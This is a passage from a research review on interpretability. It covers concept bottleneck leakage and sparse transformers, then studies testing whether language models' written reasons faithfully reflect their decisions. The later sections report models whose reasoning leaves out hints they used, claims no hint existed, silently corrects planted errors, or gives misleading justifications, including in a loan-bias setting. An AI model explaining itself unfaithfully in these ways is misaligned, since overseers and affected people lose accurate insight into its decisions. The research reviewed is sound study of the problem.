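The joint model did better on the birds partly because its training could alter the concepts to suit the task. A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which is called leakage. For example, the network might give "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A reader correctly sees "black wings" for both species, but *f* can use the second decimal to tell them apart.

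A single concept score can hide a lot of information. A yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A score with three decimals can take about 1,000 values, so in principle one concept's score could encode the species.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is how much knowing *A* tells you about *B*. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's representation of it, and *Y* the correct answer. Then

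$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y), \qquad \text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

The representation contains more information than the concept itself does, about the answer in the first case and about another concept in the second.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that passing on continuous probabilities raises accuracy but opens a wide channel for leakage, and describes the result as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. When information leaks, the explanation leaves out something that affected the decision. Measuring concept accuracy won't reveal the omission, because a "black wings" score can be correct for both a crow and a raven and still carry information that distinguishes them. Correcting a score by hand may also have odd effects, since it can erase this hidden information.

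Independent training reduces leakage because *f* learns only from true labels and isn't exposed to the hidden code. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training goal, which requires that each concept be predictable from its representation but doesn't prevent the representation from holding other information. The paper's model also learns to predict each representation from its concept, which discourages extra content. *Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the scores with written captions. A pretrained multimodal model, which stays fixed, describes the image in words, and a separate classifier decides from those words. Because the two never train together, no private code can develop between them.

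### Concept embeddings and their critics

Preventing leakage can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is short. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) claimed to go beyond the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Their model represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. They report that it was at least as accurate as standard networks, and that correcting its concepts improved accuracy more than in ordinary bottleneck models.

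A vector computed from the image can hold far more information than a score can. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero say that their vectors capture meaning "including and beyond" the concept labels, and they count this as an advantage. Critics call the extra information leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) developed measures of task leakage and leakage between concepts, and found both in these models. It describes the task leakage as "present by design". Concept embeddings showed that a model can predict both the task and the concepts well, but not that the named concepts account for its decisions.

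Espinosa Zarlenga argued in a 2026 paper that some leakage in these models is desirable, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody included "scales". He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, named 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which passes 500 unnamed values to the second step alongside the 22 concepts, named 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

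The hybrid needed an extra training penalty for mistakes it made when given the true concept values. Some leaky models trained without such a penalty hardly gained accuracy when their concepts were corrected. With the penalty, corrections helped the hybrid more than they helped the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

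He concludes that there is little reason to prefer the less accurate model. He makes a strong case that leaky models can use concepts sensibly, but the hybrid gains about 26 points of accuracy from unnamed values. Many small weights can together have more influence than five large ones, so a user who sees the concept list can't tell when the unnamed values determined the outcome.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. An incomplete list does leave out facts about the bird, but the explanation of the model's prediction still seems complete, because the independent model computes that prediction entirely from 22 scores. A reader can reconstruct it even when it is wrong. The tradeoff is that the independent model is wrong more than half the time, while the model with leakage is right nearly three times in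 four but can be only partly explained.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid this choice by using an opaque model as a teacher for the step from concepts to answer, without adding any unnamed values. Jia and colleagues similarly used TabPFN to choose interactions for an additive model on tabular data. A teacher can improve how the second step uses the concepts, but it can't supply a distinction that the concept list leaves out.

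### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A bottleneck for text needs a far longer list of concepts, because a general language model may write about anything. The model can learn its own list instead. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, Codebook Features, which approximates a model's internal state by combining a few vectors from a learned codebook. People can often interpret these vectors, but only after training.

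In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead named the concepts before training the model. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. The team then trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words.

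Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, it divides its internal state into named concepts, an unnamed part and a remainder. The final step is linear, so the score ℓ for a word *y* is a sum:

$$\ell_y = \underbrace{\sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y)}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{u \cdot W_y}_{\text{unnamed part}} + \underbrace{r \cdot W_y}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Here *c*ₖ is the strength of concept *k*, *e*ₖ is the vector that represents it, and *W*ᵧ is the vector for the word. The sum is exact, like the total in the additive loan model, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its term. But as with the 500 extra values in the bird model, any share of the score can come from terms without names, even though the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger training runs, the concepts contributed more to the prediction and the remainder contributed less.

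The masking also helps with deletion tests, which remove a word to measure its influence. These tests can mislead when the blank makes the input unlike the text the model was trained on. Steerling-8B learned from masked text to treat a blank as missing information, so an input with a word removed resembles its training data.

Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next word, with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module caused a small loss in performance that stayed constant with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. They also found that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of openly available models of similar size.

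The first comparison is better evidence of how much a readable design lowers performance. In the second, the open models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the bottleneck. If the other models averaged 60 points, 10 per cent would be 6 points, which many users would notice. The results also come from the company that makes the model. The company's interpretability measures mostly test whether concepts match their labels and account for the prediction, which is weaker than showing that a person can use the concepts to anticipate what the model will write.

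### Transformers with almost no connections

Another way to make a language model readable is to remove most of its connections. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights, the numbers that set each connection's strength, are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

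At each training step, the researchers let the optimiser update the weights as usual, then kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 per cent and fell gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places.

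Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks to measure interpretability. In each, the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

1. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. It removes the other nodes, such as neurons, by freezing each at its average activity.
2. The remaining part, called a circuit, must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.
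3. They count the circuit's edges, meaning its nonzero weights, and take the geometric mean over the tasks:

$$\text{circuit size} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\right)^{1/20},$$

where *E*ₜ is the number of edges for task *t*. A smaller number counts as more interpretable.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers which kind it is. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the kind of mark to the end, where the model uses it.

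Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and lead the model to close it with too few brackets. The explanation therefore has some simulatability, which a circuit's small size doesn't guarantee. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

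### The frontier and its price

Gao and colleagues define capability as loss on the training text, where lower is better. They report three main results.

- At a similar loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense one.
- Among sparse models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the loss worse.
- Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

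The third result means that making the model larger moves the frontier between loss and circuit size. A larger model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. Longer training did not have this effect, since it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

A sparse model can match a dense one's loss with circuits a sixteenth of the size, which makes it easier to read, but it needs far more compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability. A developer with a fixed budget who chose a sparse model would have to accept a much less capable one.

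Some of this extra computation might be avoidable, since the training method leaves many neurons unused. But modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. For this reason, Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specially designed hardware.

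These models are also much smaller than leading systems. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an obstacle. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. They consider training an interpretable frontier model this way infeasible, and suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones.

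To help explain an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark had opened and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with the other kind. This is an early result on very simple behaviour, but the method would let people keep using the accurate model.

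### Does a small circuit describe the model?

A circuit can be small and easy to understand without being faithful. Jacob Drori repeated the work on simple English sentences in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was right over 95 per cent of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a sensible task about pronouns. Removing nodes had apparently given the model an ability it didn't already have.

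In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. These circuits had used the opposite-gender rule, so anyone who relied on them would have misunderstood the model.

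Drori blames the method of searching for circuits and says his results don't count against sparse training itself. He also removed nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, but they acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness. Circuit size shares a weakness with the Counterfactual Test, because a method optimized only for a good score can get one without describing the model.

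Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. A language model looks at the places in a text where removing the weight changes the predictions most, and writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For the rule to pass, switching the weight on only where the rule applies must restore at least 75 per cent of the performance lost by removing it, and switching it on only where the rule doesn't apply must restore at most 25 per cent. The rule must also hold reliably on new text.

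In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a short description that passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model trained on different text. When a sparse and a dense model shared the same design and training text, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. Sparse training therefore seems to make a model's parts easier to describe. But even in the best case, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short description that passed, and the descriptions only cover when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

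## Are more accurate language models more faithful about their reasons?

A bank that asks an ordinary language model about a loan has only the model's written reasons to go on, because it can't trace the answer through named concepts or a small circuit. If accuracy and faithfulness trade off in these models, then as a model gets better at predicting who will repay, its written reasons will less closely match how it decides.

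Some early research pointed that way, but most later studies did not. Very small models explain their decisions badly, and larger ones do better. Among more capable models, neither size nor accuracy is consistently linked to faithfulness, and some evidence suggests that training matters more.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a chain of thought can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. They changed prompts to push the model towards a particular answer, for example by starting with solved multiple-choice questions whose options they had reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. These changes strongly influenced the answers, but, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes, the reasoning never mentioned them. A bank could create the same problem by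 accident. If every example application in its prompt is a refusal, the model may refuse the next applicant because of that pattern but write that her debts are too high.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They put hints in the prompts and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hints the model had used. Han and colleagues cite this paper among several which found that reasoning models frequently write plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases in which a hint changed a model's answer but its reasoning stated that the prompt contained no hint.

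Reasoning models still seem to be generally more faithful than models without reasoning training, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same pattern on ordinary prompts with no planted hint, though even the reasoning models were sometimes unfaithful.

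Hint tests are a poor way to compare models of different accuracy. A more capable model may ignore a misleading hint, leaving the tester nothing to score. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint isn't always a fault. For example, a hint might make the model examine one option first, but the reasons it then writes could still be the ones that determined its answer.

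Like the Counterfactual Test, most hint tests look only for omissions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) also checks for false attributions. It has the model end its response with a line listing the outside information it relied on. Leaving out a piece that influenced the answer is an omission error, and listing a piece that didn't is a false attribution error.

### Do better models depend less on what they write?

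In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues used a score that rises when shortening a model's reasoning changes more of its answers. It was below 10 per cent on some tasks and above 60 per cent on others. More capable models often depended less on their reasoning, which is the clearest early evidence for a trade-off. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model.

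*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what that evidence means. It repeats part of the experiment on three families of open models, then adjusts the faithfulness measure for the models' tendency to favour certain answer options. Accuracy accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the adjusted measure. This may be because larger models already hold in their weights the knowledge that a smaller model has to write out, so their answers depend less on the written reasoning.

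Lanham and colleagues' result therefore shows a trade-off between capability and causal faithfulness, at least on questions that are easy for the model, but it doesn't show that more capable models' reasoning is a worse description of how they decide.

### Planted mistakes in twelve reasoning models

*RFEval*, the benchmark that inserts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, also tests dependence, but it additionally requires the reasoning and the answer to support each other. Han and colleagues ran it on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 7,186 questions from seven tasks, including programming, mathematics, legal decisions and judging whether a research paper should be accepted. The models were faithful in 50.3 per cent of cases overall, with scores ranging from 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

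Four families included a smaller and a larger model:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 42.0% (8 billion parameters) | 73.3% (32 billion) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 61.4% (7 billion) | 64.2% (32 billion) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | 58.5% (8 billion) | 56.5% (70 billion) |
| gpt-oss | 32.1% (20 billion) | 27.5% (120 billion) |

Model size has no consistent effect here. The large gain in the first row is partly an artefact, because the smaller Qwen3 model often wrote no reasoning on the paper-review task and so almost always failed it. By a rough calculation, the smaller model scores about 49 per cent on the other six tasks and the larger about 72 per cent.

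Han and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and faithfulness by correlating each model's scores on each task, after removing the average differences between models and between tasks. The correlation was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31, so the data are compatible with no link or a modest positive one.

But the correlation of 0.09 excludes differences between models. It means that a given model isn't reliably more faithful on the tasks where it is unusually accurate. A bank choosing between two models can't use it to judge whether the more accurate one is also more faithful. Before the adjustment, Han and colleagues found only a shallow trend, and 12 models from a handful of families are too few for a firm conclusion.

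Most failures came after the planted argument, when different parts of the output supported different answers. Suppose a calculation error in the planted argument puts the applicant's debts at 30 per cent of her income, and the argument concludes that the bank should lend to her. The model may add a paragraph of reasons for lending and then correctly recommend refusal, without pointing out the error. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

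They think such corrections are more likely in tasks where every step has to be right, because the model can't finish without repairing a local mistake. Models were faithful in only 24.2 per cent of programming cases and 28.1 per cent of mathematics cases, compared with 70.2 per cent of legal decisions, where a reader could defend more than one line of argument. An accurate model thus loses marks if it corrects the planted mistake without saying so, while a model that follows the mistake to a wrong answer can score as perfectly faithful.

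An attentive reader can see when the reasons contradict the decision, so these contradictions are less dangerous than the omissions in the hint studies, where the reasoning looks complete.

### Training that rewards only the right answer

Developers usually turn a base model into a reasoning model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems and receives a reward, typically for a correct final answer in the right format. Han and colleagues took two seven-billion-parameter models and compared versions of each that had been through different stages. This comes closer to isolating a cause than comparing unrelated models does.

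| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model lowered faithfulness by about 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. The other comparisons are less reliable because the planted argument has to oppose the answer the model would otherwise have given. Only 42 per cent of the questions met that condition for the base version of Olmo, compared with 70 per cent or more for its trained versions.

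Han and colleagues also applied a published reward formula for reasoning steps to the outputs of four DeepSeek models. The average reward was 0.63 for outputs whose parts supported the same answer and 0.67 for outputs that contradicted themselves. Training on that reward would not encourage a model to give reasons consistent with its answer.

These results support one version of the claim that training makes explanations worse, since rewarding accuracy alone seems to have reduced a form of faithfulness. But the reward can't be the whole cause, because reinforcement learning applied directly to the base version of MiMo left its score almost unchanged. Nobody has yet explained why the reduction appeared only after fine-tuning.

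### Explanations that predict behaviour

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines whether explanations mention the words that affect a model's answers. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They made 20,000 word insertions in each of three sets of common-sense questions. On every measure they tried, models that answered more questions correctly gave more faithful explanations, and within each family the larger models did better.

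Even the largest models left important words out of their explanations. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read about an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It first gave a 0.2 per cent probability that this followed from the description. Inserting "greyish" before "building" raised the figure to 93.8 per cent. The model then explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning the colour.

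Part of the trend comes from models at the bottom of the range. Some of the smallest couldn't put their answers in the requested format, which Siegel and colleagues counted as wrong, and a model with that much trouble following instructions will probably also struggle to write a useful explanation. Siegel and colleagues also warn that the common-sense tasks may make good models look more faithful than they are, because a sensible-sounding explanation can be true by coincidence.

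Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), including Siegel, used harder material and more capable models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people drawn from real datasets and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two features, first without the first model's explanation and then with it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases, using five different language models to make the predictions.

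Explanations from each of the 18 models raised observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' errors. If an observer were right about 70 of 100 applicants without explanations, the best explanations would raise that to about 81.

An explanation might help only because the observer learns about heart disease from it, which is the problem Hong and Roth found with chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues tested this by showing observers an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model draws on the same associations when it decides and when it explains, which would give its own explanations an advantage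 without any self-observation. Under either interpretation, those explanations help an observer predict the model's next decision.

Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size across all six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family, but they found no clear pattern among the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Letting models reason for longer brought little improvement. The table gives the share of explanations that were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

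| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 7.4% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1 billion) | 6.2% (27 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

The rate roughly halves between the smallest open models and the mid-sized ones, then hardly changes. Google's cheaper model does better than its flagship.

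One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

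Unlike that case, the overall pattern doesn't suggest that models are hiding a social preference. On the income questions, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the second person's education differed from the first's, and about 1.25 times as likely when the occupation did. Differences in sex, race or age barely changed the rate. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task. This is weak reassurance for a bank, because Siegel and colleagues cite other work on hiring, loan approval and university admissions in which eight leading models relied on gender, race, religion and English proficiency without mentioning them.

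### Naming what would reverse the decision

A refused applicant may care less about how the model generally behaves than about what she would have to change to get a different decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. The texts were film reviews, which the model had classified as positive or negative, and sentence pairs, for which it had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model and counted how often its classification changed.

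| Model | Film reviews flipped | Sentence pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across both tasks and three prompt styles, the flip rate rose on average by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 15). The rise was steep among small models and much flatter among large ones. On film reviews, the flip rate rose by only 2.5 points between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. That is a little over three doublings, so a rise of 12 points per doubling would have added 37.

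The prompt affected the explanations even when the model stayed the same. In one version, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only those. These edits overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they didn't flip the answer more reliably. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 42.5 to 60.2 per cent, while the flip rate dropped from 92.0 to 82.4 per cent, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

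A flipped answer shows that the explanation is valid, but not that it is minimal. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience. The model rewrites the review and replaces all three complaints with praise, though changing one might have been enough.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both properties with small tables. For each of three tasks, they listed every combination of values for two to four features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, and had seven models classify all of them. For any case, they could then look up the nearest one that a model classified differently and compare it with the one the model named.

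When the models were asked only what would have changed the prediction, their suggestions were usually valid but far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers every time. But when it explained why it had valued a house below 1.5 million dollars, 46 per cent of its suggestions were the most extreme house in the dataset, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Across all the models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of suggestions were the nearest case that worked.

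When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models overcorrected. On the income task, most of the changes they suggested were too small, and the share of valid answers fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The share of exact answers rose to 14.9 per cent on average, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

The models could reliably calculate the distance between two cases, but they apparently couldn't predict their own decisions. Unstable decisions don't seem to explain the invalid suggestions. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one Llama model, 91.4 per cent of its invalid suggestions stayed invalid under every wording.

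Neither general ability nor extra reasoning made a clear difference in this experiment. That seems to conflict with the improvement of 12 points per doubling, but the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues found most of their improvement below that size. The two studies also set different standards for success. An edit to a film review counts as a success if it flips the answer, even if it changes more than necessary.

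### The kind of explanation matters more than the model

These studies compare models while holding the kind of explanation fixed. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth instead compared several kinds of explanation for the same three models. The models answered questions about short passages, and another language model predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

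The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, before or after answering. Others came from a feature attribution method, which alters parts of the passage and records which parts influence the answer most. Hong and Roth turned its output into a plain statement that the model had relied on a certain sentence or word. The table shows the gain in the observer's accuracy, in percentage points.

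| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The gain differs by up to 24 points between kinds of explanation from the same model, and by at most 7 points between models giving the same kind of explanation, though these three models are close in size. Comparing one model's chain of thought with another's brief justification would therefore be a poor way to tell which model is more faithful.

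The influential sentence helped far more than the explanations the models gave after answering, even though it came in a stiff template. Having a language model rewrite the attribution in better prose removed most of the benefit. Chains of thought helped most, though much of that gain probably came from facts about the passage.

### Why the studies disagree

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* lists some studies in which more accurate models are less faithful and others in which larger models are more faithful. Much of this conflict arises because the studies' tests measure different things.

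Two models might both refuse a loan applicant because her debts are half her income, and both write down that reason. The smaller model has to write out the division to get it right, while the larger one can calculate the ratio without writing it out. If a tester changes the written figure to 30 per cent, the smaller model approves the loan and the larger one still refuses. The smaller model is therefore more faithful on a test of causal dependence. But both explanations describe the decision equally well, and a reader could use either to predict how the model would treat the next applicant. As models improve, they can therefore depend less on their written reasons even if those reasons stay as accurate or become more accurate.

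The range of model sizes also matters. Siegel et al. and Kalyvas et al. both included models with about a billion parameters and found strong effects of size. Mayne et al. (2025) tested no models that small and found no effect. Mayne et al. (2026) tested both small and large models and found an effect mainly among the small ones. These results fit a relationship that rises steeply at first and then levels off, but not a general trade-off.

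Researchers can also compare individual answers instead of whole models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses reasoning chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the unfaithful chains, 69 per cent led to wrong answers, compared with only about 30 per cent of the faithful ones (inferred from the reported figures). Wrong answers and misleading reasons therefore tend to occur together, the opposite of what would be expected from a trade-off. The labels may exaggerate this link, because people who see a wrong answer may be quicker to judge the reasoning unfaithful.

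The same study's results are discouraging for inexpensive automatic checks of faithfulness. Measures based on a model's behaviour could distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning to some extent when the answer was right, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. A language model acting as judge kept some ability to tell the two apart on wrong answers, but was much less reliable than on right ones.

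Finally, size, accuracy and training method usually change together. A developer that builds a larger model often gives it different data and more reinforcement learning, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which change affected the explanations. In *RFEval*, gpt-oss-120b scored 46 points below a Qwen model about a quarter of its size, and the companies that made them used different training methods. The experiments on MiMo and Olmo avoid most of this problem by starting from the same base model, but they cover only two small models and one definition of faithfulness. In a larger experiment, researchers could train several copies of a capable model to the same accuracy by different methods, then run tests of both dependence and prediction on each copy.

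## Does requiring checkable reasons cost accuracy?

The language models in those comparisons wrote whatever reasons their usual training had led them to write. A bank could instead train its model to give reasons that a loan officer can check. That training could cause the model to make more mistakes, but it could also reduce them, because a model that writes out its reasoning often gets more answers right.

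### When written reasons help

Writing out reasoning helps most on problems with several steps. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, four language models answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. On average, they got 24.6 per cent right when they answered at once and 80.9 per cent when they reasoned step by step first. Reasoning first made almost no difference on commonsense questions and sentence pairs, probably because written reasoning lets a model store intermediate results and those tasks have few of them.

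The same researchers also tested explanations in the prompt. Each prompt contained six solved examples, with or without an explanation for each answer. The table gives average accuracy across the four models.

| Task | No explanations | Written by the model itself | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% |
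| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| Judging causes in a story | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised accuracy on five of the six tasks, though by very different amounts. The models' own explanations raised it on only two. The content of the explanations mattered as well as their format, since shuffling them among the examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on their source.

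These gains don't show that faithful explanations make a model more accurate, because an explanation in a prompt can teach a model something useful without describing how that model decides. GPT-4o-mini's explanations couldn't describe how a Llama model decides. The models' own explanations didn't describe their decisions either, because the researchers chose examples that each model had answered wrongly, gave it the right answer and asked it to explain that answer. Picking the self-explanations that scored highest on a faithfulness test added only about one point on average, and the two faithfulness tests disagreed about roughly half of the explanations.

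### A claim that the trade-off disappears

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, goes further and argues that the trade-off exists only because developers treat explaining and predicting as separate jobs. Li's system uses a language model with three prompts to predict outcomes from tables of data. The model uses the first prompt to write a list of rules from past cases, such as "customers with a high balance are more likely to leave if they joined recently". It uses the second to apply the rules to new cases, and the third to rewrite the rules after seeing the cases it got wrong. Li runs this loop from about 50 starting prompts and keeps the claims that appear in most of the resulting explanations.

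A theorem supports the design. Let *P* be the true distribution of cases and outcomes, and *Q* the distribution that would hold if the explanation were right. Let *f*<sub>Q</sub> be the best model for *Q*, *f*\* the best model for *P*, *R* the expected loss under *P*, and *B* the largest possible loss on one case. Then

$$R(f_Q) - R(f^*) \;\le\; 2B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

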